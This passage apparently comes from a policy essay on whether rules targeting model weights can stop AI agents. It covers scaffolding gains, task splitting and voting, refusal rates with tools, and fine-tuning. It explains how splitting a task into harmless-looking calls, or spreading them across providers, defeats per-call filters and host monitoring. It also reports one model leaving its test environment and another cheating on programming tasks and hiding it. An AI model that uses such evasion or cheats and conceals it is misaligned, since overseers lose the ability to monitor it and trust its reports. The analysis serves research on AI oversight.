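A better model soon roughly matched the result of a long search with the old model, using far less code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists a score of 52.8% for the next model in the series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code.

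Refining a scaffold that already works may bring much less. Liu and Han describe a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. In their own tests, running Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code changed its score on the 45 hardest faults by at most one task. These diminishing returns are consistent with a frozen-weight ceiling, but they could also mean that developers were improving things the tests didn't measure, such as user convenience.

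### Better weights in simple scaffolds

METR's measurements show how much agents can improve while their scaffolds stay fairly simple. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 90 times as long as GPT-4's.

Comparisons between working scaffolds show no difference nearly that large. METR doubted that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex would more than double the ordinary version's time horizon. A doubling would still be large, but METR estimated in January that time horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024, so new models would soon have matched it.

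METR's scaffolds varied somewhat. It used an earlier loop called Modular, which is very similar to ReAct, and added Triframe for models that reason at length before answering. It also matched scaffolds to models, because early results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Newer models may also produce more text for each task, in which case part of the growth comes from extra computation during use.

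The estimates are uncertain, though none of the following problems is large enough to cancel a 90-fold increase. Starace notes that METR treats the estimates as lower bounds because better prompting and scaffolding could raise them, and that for an earlier paper it had spent two to three weeks of engineering time on the scaffolds for two models but less on the rest. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. It also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has reached.

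Scores on SWE-bench Verified show the same trend with a scaffold that changed very little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model developer's own scaffold scored higher than mini-SWE-agent, but the gap shrank from about 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 3 Pro. These tasks are public, so the answers may have been in the training data of some of the later models.

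Strong models can still benefit from good scaffolds. Starace predicted before his experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the prediction failed. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger than the models before it, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold.

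METR's results also don't show what the same weights could have done without a loop. METR measured every time horizon with the model inside a scaffold, and a model can't complete a task in one call if the task requires running programs and reacting to the output. The growth in time horizons shows that newer weights made much better use of simple scaffolds. Much of that improvement may come from agent training.

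### Adding ability or exposing it

Sometimes a scaffold clearly adds something the model lacked. In Liu and Han's first tests, the agents could use the internet, and in 71% of runs with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published repair for the fault they were supposed to fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from a website on 351 of the tasks it solved. With that website blocked, it still solved 237 of them. For the other 114, the network connection had supplied an answer that the agent did not find by itself.

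Both the software and the model contributed to the results on programs for Amazon's chips. The compiler's error messages named functions and rules that the model had got wrong, but the model still had to understand the messages and correct its program. Tang and colleagues gave the same tools to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded on 15% of a set of 60 tasks, compared with 63.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The compiler was equally informative for both models, so most of the difference must come from the weights.

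In other experiments the scaffold mainly removed an obstacle. Lewis's better scaffold kept old test results from filling the context window, but gave the model no new facts about the software. The model then repaired faults it could also repair when it had more room. Rodionov's program for restarting games followed an instruction the model already had. In both cases it is reasonable to say that the scaffold exposed skill in the weights, although an inspector who used the worse scaffold wouldn't have seen it.

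The measurements suggest that a basic loop with suitable tools provides most of the accuracy gain that scaffolds can offer, and that refining the scaffold further usually adds little. With that loop, an agent's performance depends mainly on its model. An inspector who tests a model in a simple loop, with enough context and the right tools, will therefore usually get a fair idea of what it can do in other general scaffolds.

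Testing the model with single calls would be much less informative. On the chip programs, an inspector using single calls would have recorded success rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 14% for the small Qwen model, and might have concluded that Qwen was more capable. With the loop, Opus scored nearly four times as high as Qwen.

An inspector also can't test tools that don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. It is hard to tell from the measurements how wide the buffer should be. A buffer of 5 points would often have been enough for a swap between two working coding scaffolds, but GPT-6 Astra would have needed 37 points and the chip programs 71.

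## How can one long task be split into many harmless-looking calls?

In Martin's shop, every call contained the whole goal and the full record, so an inspector who read only the fifth call could have worked out that something was buying tea for a shop, one step at a time. A scaffold doesn't have to send that much. It can use *task splitting*, which means dividing one long task into many separate calls, none of which shows the whole task.

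### Why a test of single calls cannot detect an agent

Suppose a regulator requires a filter that checks the input and output of each call and blocks the call if it looks like the work of an agent. A person asks, "Which of these three halls offers the best value for 120 people?" and reads the answer. Later, a scaffold sends the same question, receives the same answer and books the hall. The text of the two calls is identical, so a filter strict enough to block the scaffold would also block the person.

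The scaffold's call is part of an agent because of what happens before and after it. Agency is therefore a property of the sequence. The model keeps nothing between calls, so there is no record of the sequence unless someone stores one.

### Twelve questions about a conference

Suppose Ruth, who chairs a beekeepers' association, wants to hold a weekend conference in May. Her nephew writes a program that sends a model these questions, each in a fresh call, and acts on the answers.

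| | Question sent to the model | What the code does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of these four weekends avoids the public holidays? | Saves the date |
| 2 | Which of these three halls offers the best value for 120 people? | Saves the hall |
| 3 | Please write a short email asking a hall for its price on 15 and 16 May. | Sends the email |
| 4 | Does this reply offer the hall, and at what price? | Pays the deposit, or returns to question 2 without that hall |
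| 5 | Which of these ten people has written most about bee diseases? | Saves the name |
| 6 | Please write an invitation to give a 40-minute talk on bee diseases. | Sends the invitation |
| 7 | Does this reply accept the invitation? | Adds the speaker, or returns to question 5 without that person |
| 8 | What is a sensible order for these six talks, with lunch at one? | Publishes the timetable |
| 9 | If one guest in six is vegetarian, how many of 120 lunches should be vegetarian? | Orders the lunches |
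| 10 | What ticket price covers £5,400 if 120 people pay? | Opens ticket sales at £45 |
| 11 | Please write 80 words advertising a weekend of talks about bees. | Sends them to a newsletter |
| 12 | Please write a thank-you note to someone who gave a talk. | Sends it on the Monday |

Every question reads like a request for ordinary advice, and several give no hint of a conference. The code contains the plan. It sets the order of the questions, copies earlier answers into later questions, and determines what happens if a hall or a speaker refuses.

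Ruth could instead keep the plan in a notebook and type the twelve questions and send the emails herself, and the text of every call would be the same.

Another model could also do the planning. The program might send it a list of what has happened so far and ask, "What should someone organising a conference do next?" That would make the system more flexible, because Ruth's nephew's code can handle a refusal but not a flooded hall. The planning calls would show the whole task, though they too would read as requests for advice. Ruth could run a small planning model on her own laptop and send only the twelve narrow questions to a stronger model elsewhere.

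### How reliability falls with length

Each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, Ruth's twelve steps succeed 89% of the time, but 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time. Setting *pⁿ* equal to one half gives the length that the system completes half the time:

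*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the same formula for any target success rate. They stress that small improvements per step matter a great deal over a long task. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length by ten, to about 693 steps.

A scaffold can get such an improvement from the same weights by sending the model each question several times and taking the majority answer. If each of three independent answers is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 99.97% when *p* is 0.99.

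| Answers per step | Majority is right | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 |
| 3 | 99.97% | about 2,300 |
| 5 | 99.999% | about 70,000 |

Three times as many calls therefore make it possible to complete a task more than 30 times as long. Voting on each step works much better than voting on the finished task, because a model that gets a single step right 99% of the time will almost never get all 2,300 steps right.

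Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, because an agent can notice and repair a mistake, and the failure rate may change during the task. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate roughly fitted METR's data on tasks of different lengths. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes less likely as a task continues.

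But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. It gets through the first hour 50% of the time. It gets through two hours 41% of the time, well above the 25% that a constant failure rate would predict, because most of the tasks still going after an hour are easy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it's impossible to tell these explanations apart from curves like METR's, and that repeated runs of the same task can help. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task, although this result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

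Splitting can itself improve *p*. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Planting more wrong totals in the earlier conversation made later answers worse. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. A scaffold can avoid it for other models by starting a new call at each step and sending only the current total, though one wrong total would still carry forward.

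### When the votes share a mistake

Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from one answer to the next. Suppose half of a model's 1% error rate comes from questions it always gets wrong in the same way. Asking again can't correct those, so however many votes the scaffold takes, each step still fails at least 0.5% of the time and the task length stays below about 140 steps.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Let *N* voters each be right with probability *p*, and let ρ be the average correlation between them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of correct votes is

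*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

With ρ = 0.2, fifteen voters give the same variance as about four independent ones, and no number of voters can do better than five independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models and likewise concludes that shared errors leave some risk of a wrong decision, however large the committee is.

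Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Someone who splits a task can therefore trust a calculation of how much voting reduces errors only after checking how often repeated answers are wrong at the same time.

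### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made that check and then used a system called MAKER to complete a very long version of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks, arranged with the smallest on top, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *D* disks takes at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575.

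Models do badly when they must write out a long solution in one go. Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI laboratory led the work, describes earlier tests in which reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes such failures on a version of the puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors, the kind that voting can correct.

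MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Its scaffold worked through the puzzle as follows:

1. It made a separate call for each move, containing the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move left the smallest disk alone, the strategy was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk.
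2. The model output the next move and the resulting position.
3. The code discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.
4. It repeated the same call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then put the winning position into the next call.

If the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, a required lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

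1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of roughly one in a thousand on answers of normal length. At that rate, a two-vote lead would leave about one expected mistake per million steps, and a three-vote lead about one per billion. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

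MAKER made every move correctly. In an earlier check, the researchers ran the model twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, separate answers did sometimes contain the same mistake. One step needed 18 votes because several answers misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The current position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs. Each step has one short correct answer, so code can compare votes exactly. The researchers defined the steps in advance and supplied the strategy, although they note that models often produce the same strategy on their own.

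Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle without any model. They chose it to test whether a model could carry out a known plan reliably. The result is good evidence that scaffolding can make a small model reliable over a very long task, but no evidence that it can make a small model work out a hard plan. If a model fails a 300-move puzzle in one call, an inspector can't conclude that the same weights would fail an equally long or longer task split into many calls.

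Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show that the success of splitting and voting depends heavily on the puzzle. They tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 (168 moves). Most steps were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and it repeated the same mistake when the scaffold queried it again.

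To address this, they split the task less strictly. When the votes disagreed, their scaffold had the model work out eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, so that the consequences of a bad move could become visible. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini then succeeded in 76% of runs. They also found that different models tended to fail on different steps, so mixing models might help here, unlike in the questions on Colombian law.

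### What splitting loses

Someone also has to know how to split the task. Ruth's nephew could write twelve questions because the jobs involved in organising a conference are already familiar. Meyerson and colleagues tried to automate the splitting in a small experiment on multiplication. Some calls to the model proposed ways to break up each problem, and others voted on the proposals. The system solved all its five-digit problems and 95% of its six-digit ones, but there are well-known ways to break up multiplication. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) favours splitting but concedes that it moves work to a surrounding program that somebody has to build and maintain. It also doubts that the approach extends to things like the voice of a piece of prose, where the parts have no clear labels.

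Narrow calls also leave out facts that turn out to matter. Suppose one of Ruth's speakers uses a wheelchair and the cheapest hall has steps at the entrance. No question mentions both the speaker and the hall, so each answer is sensible, but the conference ends up in a building the speaker can't get into. Her nephew could add a line about access, but only if he thought of it beforehand. A person who had all the information might have noticed the problem.

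*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses records of real research agents to estimate such losses in systems where agents pass work to other agents and receive summaries back. It estimates that with each extra layer of agents, only about 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the final answer still do. About one instruction in sixteen leads the receiving agent to do the wrong work.

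These figures are rough because he counted a search result as lost if the agent's next output didn't mention it, although an agent may have good reason to ignore a result. The estimate for misunderstood instructions also depends heavily on one type of system. He does find that splitting has an advantage, since a mistake in a helper's separate record can disappear with that record instead of staying in the main one for the rest of the task.

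A controlled experiment on tax suggests that moderate splitting may work best. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same five decisions about value-added tax among different numbers of agents, using 40 invented cases. One agent making all five decisions got 72% right, five agents making one decision each got 77%, and two arrangements in between both got 83%. The gap between 77% and 83% was too small to pass the test Santos had set in advance. With five agents, most mistakes arose in the last decision, which depends on all the others. When Santos planted one false but correctly formatted record, the most finely divided arrangements were affected most, because their later agents had less information to check it against.

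Splitting a task can also be expensive, though Ruth's twelve questions would cost pennies. Santos cites an Anthropic research system that did 90% better on an internal test than a single agent but used about 15 times as many tokens. MAKER needed more than three million calls for its million moves, and each call repeated the rules and the strategy. This was affordable because the model was small and cheap.

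### Who can see the whole sequence

The same method works for harmful tasks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people could do more harm with several models than with any one of them, even when each model was safe by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing harmful requests into harmless-looking ones increased misuse, though only modestly on questions about computer security. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its models for espionage by presenting the work as small, innocent-looking requests.

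The company hosting the model is in the best position to notice that the calls form one task. If Ruth's program sends all twelve questions from one account, and the host keeps records and reads them together, it will be obvious that they all concern one conference. The host might also notice that each question arrives a second after the previous answer and contains part of it, which suggests that a program is sending them. But the records contain only the calls. If Ruth typed slowly and sent the emails herself, or if her program waited a few minutes between questions, the host would have trouble telling whether a person or a program was making the calls. The host would also need to know which calls belong together, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell.

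Ruth's program could also send four questions to each of three companies. Each company would then have a third of the sequence, and none could reconstruct the rest unless they shared their records. If she ran the model on her own computer, no company would have any record of the calls.

Meyerson and colleagues expect splitting tasks to make AI safer, because a call with a narrow purpose and little information is easier to audit and restrict. That is true for an operator who has the whole plan and wants to control each part. But the same narrowness removes most of the evidence an outsider would need to find out what the operator is doing.

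Some outsiders would still see the results wherever Ruth ran the model. The hall would have a booking, the caterer would have an order for 120 lunches, and the bank would have a list of payments.

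## Can training keep a model from working as an agent?

If Ruth runs the model on her own computer, no host can watch the calls, but she still uses weights that a developer trained. A defender of tool-only rules might therefore want the developer to build the safeguard into the weights, so that every copy of the model has it. The developer could train the model to refuse agent work, or leave out agent training in the hope that the model will do such work badly. Either measure would fit a weights-only rule, because it changes the model and not the scaffold. If either worked, the argument's third premise would fail, because code and tools would no longer supply everything a compliant model lacks.

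### Recognising agent work from inside one call

A model can refuse agent work only if something in its input distinguishes that work from a request for advice. Many scaffolds send obvious signs, such as a list of tools, a log of commands and their results, and an instruction to continue until the task is finished. Training could make the model refuse input with these signs. That would stop many ready-made agents from working, and most of their users would not know how to rewrite the prompts to avoid the refusal.

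Such training would also stop some people from getting help. Someone repairing a computer may paste a log of commands and error messages into a chat window and ask what to try next, and that message looks much like an agent's record.

Martin's program, by contrast, is hard for the developer to recognize, because its calls contain few signs that the model is working as an agent. A shopkeeper who wanted advice could type the same words. Training therefore has the same limit as a filter on single calls. It cannot make the model refuse the program and still help the shopkeeper.

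Suppose the developer accepts some unnecessary refusals, and the model refuses 10% of ordinary planning questions at random. Ruth's program needs twelve answers, so it would get through the list without a refusal only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). But Ruth would have the same 28% chance if she typed the twelve questions herself.

Harmful requests are easier to recognise because the harm often shows in the text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) replaced parts of harmful requests with neutral wording to see which part most affected whether a model called a tool. The phrase naming the requested action mattered most, with an average effect of 19 percentage points across seven models. When software prompts a model for a shop's next step, the prompt contains no such phrase.

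Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests, and studies of whether models still refuse when run in a scaffold also use harmful requests. These studies are therefore indirect evidence about training a model to refuse agent work whether or not it is harmful, and they probably make such training look easier than it would be.

### Why answers in conversation may not predict an agent's behaviour

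Developers and researchers often test a model's safety by describing a situation and asking what the model would do. In one such test, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers provide little evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. Relying on these answers means assuming that they match the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences that make this doubtful.

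The first difference is in the inputs. In the paper's example, a questionnaire states that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent working in an office would instead receive a stream of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival company and one cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, with nothing to mark the email as a moral test.

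The outputs also differ, because a questionnaire usually offers a few answers, whereas an agent builds its own course of action from small steps that may each look harmless. The interaction differs too, since a questionnaire ends after one answer, while an agent receives results and adjusts to them over many rounds. Finally, a scaffold changes the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan and reason and by giving it memory. This difference overlaps with the others because the model's weights are fixed, so a scaffold can affect its processing only through the text it sends and the number of calls it makes.

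Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence for each difference. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. On a set of questions about dates, one model with access to tools scored 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. Models make more mistakes in long interactions, especially after earlier mistakes. A simple scaffold for structured reasoning raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%.

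Much of this evidence is about what a model can do, and doesn't show that its values or habits change in a scaffold. Two other findings are more relevant. Several models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues also took a model that had learned to misbehave and gave it a standard form of safety training based on people's ratings of answers. Its behaviour improved in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This experiment is directly relevant to refusal training because it tested whether the effect of training carried over from chat to agentic tasks.

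Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and describe the assumption they attack as a "yet open empirical question". They also say it is unclear how large the gap is for different amounts of training. They recommend training models inside realistic scaffolds, though they doubt this would be enough, because outsiders can put a released model into scaffolds its developer never used.

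### Refusal rates with and without tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of chat and agent settings. The researchers gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions, using requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

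| Model | Plain chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools listed, reply in words | Tools listed, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often in the last condition than in plain chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Most of the drop came from listing the tools and telling the model to use them. Instructions to behave like an agent made little difference by themselves.

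In chat tests alone, the smaller Llama model would have seemed slightly safer than the larger one. With tools, the larger one refused about six times as often. The chat and tool-use rates are not perfectly comparable, because another model judged the chat answers while code checked the agents' tool calls. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and developers' newest models might do better.

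In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often a matching request led to a forbidden action once the model had tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to detect 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data. Across five models, between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to a forbidden action under ordinary prompting. Their scaffold had no memory or planning, so this happened even without an agent loop.

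The 10% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it belongs to Command R 7B, which seems less likely to use tools in general. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule, but it also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts with tools also named the ones to use, so the presence of tools was not the only difference between the versions.

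A model can even refuse a task in writing while requesting the forbidden action in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs for *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to the law paper with nearly the same title). They found 219 such cases even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. That is a small fraction of the several thousand runs with those instructions, but an inspector who read only the text would have counted each one as safe.

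Part of the difference between chat and agents exists by definition, because a model without tools cannot act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave two models identical prompts with and without tools, and found forbidden actions only with tools. The useful finding is that the models refused the same prompts when they could only answer in text. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that harm follows. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46% of harmful requests put to it directly, but gave a successful harmful answer to just 2.7%.

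Refusal training also appears to carry over partly to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models a tool for reading web pages. Depending on the model, they called it for 95% to 100% of harmless requests and 8% to 90% of harmful ones. The researchers then trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without any practice at refusing tool calls. Harmful calls became less common in the three cases where the model still used tools normally. Some harmful calls remained, and each result came from a single training run.

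Instructions can help too. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refusals that failed to carry over fell from 25% to 3% for one Gemma model, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. However, the scaffold supplies those instructions, so a rule on weights can't guarantee their presence.

A developer could probably close more of the gap for openly harmful requests by training and testing refusals with tools. That would do little about Martin's program, because its calls contain nothing for the model to refuse.

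### Leaving agent training out

If developers leave out agent training, the model doesn't need to recognize when software is using it as an agent, because a model that is bad at choosing next steps will be bad at it whether a person or a program asks. How much this limits the model depends on how well it can still work in a loop. In ReAct, PaLM-540B managed simple tasks without agent training, but that is little evidence of how such a model would do on harder ones.

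Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) provide a better comparison in *DCAS*. They ran two Qwen models and four agent-trained versions of them on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Three of the scaffolds appeared in earlier comparisons. The fourth, OpenHands, is open source, and researchers often use it to collect training data. The table shows the percentage of software faults each model repaired.

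| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, trained from it | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, trained from it | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

In OpenHands, the models without the extra training repaired roughly half as many faults as the others. Leaving out the training removed a lot of ability, but a program that repairs a quarter of real software faults is still a working agent. Thangarajah and colleagues call the two Qwen models "untrained base models", which is misleading because both had already been trained to follow instructions and may have had some practice with tools. A model with no such practice might do worse.

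The paper is mainly about what happens when an agent-trained model moves to a new scaffold. The Nebius model fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite this 29-point loss and add that base models vary far less, which is true only in percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost nearly three quarters of its score between the same two scaffolds, a larger share than the Nebius model lost. The 29-point figure also comes from comparing a published OpenHands score with Thangarajah and colleagues' own run in mini-SWE-agent.

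SWE-Lego fell even more, to 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool requests, so most runs contained no usable action. This was the only case out of 16 in which an agent-trained model did worse than the model it came from. In every other case, agent training helped even in an unfamiliar scaffold, though often by much less.

Agent training therefore gives a model both familiarity with a particular scaffold and more general skills. A developer could not keep the model from working in other scaffolds by training it in only one, although it might work less well in them.

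### Skills from a fixed workflow

Leaving out agent training also does not remove skills that a model gains from other training. *Kimi-Dev* shows how much of an agent's skill can come from practice on single questions. In that paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 72 billion weights mainly to repair software in a fixed workflow rather than an agent loop. Code prompted the model to identify the files containing the fault, then to write a repair, and separately to write a test that would reveal the fault.

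The model first trained on about 150 billion tokens of real software repairs and artificial examples, then on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded repairs that passed the tests and tests that caught the fault. Because that stage rewarded single answers, a rule against practice on multi-step tasks with tools might well allow this training.

Yang and colleagues then trained the model to work as an agent, using only 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software in a loop. The agent repaired 48.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

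To find out how much the earlier stages had contributed, the researchers gave different amounts of the same recordings to the original Qwen model and to versions saved after each stage. The fully trained version needed only 100 recordings to match the original model's best result with all 5,016, a 48-fold difference in tokens. The workflow training had evidently taught the model much of what an agent needs, such as finding the faulty file and checking a repair.

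The experiment is not a clean test of omission, because the first stage included about 20 billion tokens of artificial examples containing reasoning and agent-like interactions. The researchers used these examples four times, so the examples made up more than half of the 150 billion tokens and may account for some of the head start.

The format of the work also seems to matter. Without training on any agent recordings, the version saved before reinforcement learning did better in a loop than the final version. Yang and colleagues suggest that the final version had adapted too closely to the fixed workflow. A developer who left out agent training might get a model that is similarly clumsy in a loop, but a small number of recordings was enough to remove the problem.

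*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly that training AI to be more effective tends to make it "more driven" and more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 leaving its test environment to repair a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks and hiding it. These anecdotes don't compare models trained with and without practice on multi-step tasks. *Kimi-Dev* supports only the narrower claim that training without such practice can build the skills an agent uses. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether that training makes models more driven.

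### Retraining by someone who has the weights

Both measures are vulnerable to *fine-tuning*, or further training on a relatively small set of examples. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe current safety training as a shallow wrapper around abilities that remain in the model, and cite three studies in which cheap fine-tuning restored suppressed abilities. If training a model to refuse agent work were equally shallow, anyone with the model's weights could probably undo it too.

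When a developer omits agent training, the holder has to add ability that was never there, which should be harder. The results from *Kimi-Dev* suggest that it is still cheap. Even the original Qwen model, without the workflow training, succeeded in about 39% of its attempts after learning from the 5,016 recordings, compared with 48% for the fully trained version. (These percentages come from adding up the repairs that Yang and colleagues counted over three runs.)

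The recordings contained about 400 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so the total for a model with 72 billion weights is

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ calculations.

A chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations per second would need about 120 hours. In practice, a model this large needs several chips at once, and they would be idle some of the time, but a small company could easily afford the work. The first stage of *Kimi-Dev*'s own training used about 370 times as many tokens.

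Thangarajah and colleagues improved a Qwen coding model with even less data, fine-tuning it on 576 successful repairs recorded in Claude Code. Its score in that scaffold rose from 42.8% to 52.8%, but it gained only 1.6 and 3.8 points in two scaffolds that weren't used in training. Because the model was already a fairly good agent, the result doesn't show how little data it would take to create one.

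The good recordings came from models that were already skilled agents. Yang and colleagues used recordings of an Anthropic model, and Thangarajah and colleagues used recordings of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. If every developer had left out agent training from the start, there would have been no skilled agents to copy. But both sets of recordings are now public, so banning agent training today would not remove them.

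Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service that will fine-tune them, so someone who can only send calls to a hosted model cannot retrain it. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, unlike the conversion described in the argument's third premise. A rule against agent training would cover the new version, and an inspector who tested it could find that it was a better agent than the original. But the inspector would first have to know that the new version existed, and someone who retrains a downloaded model at home doesn't have to tell anyone.

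## Does a model built only to predict stay a tool?

Refusal training and the omission of agent training are both meant to limit a model that might otherwise work as an agent. A design rule goes further by requiring the model to be a predictor with no goal of its own. This is the strictest kind of tool, because it doesn't even give advice. A user submits a statement, and the predictor returns the probability that the statement is true.

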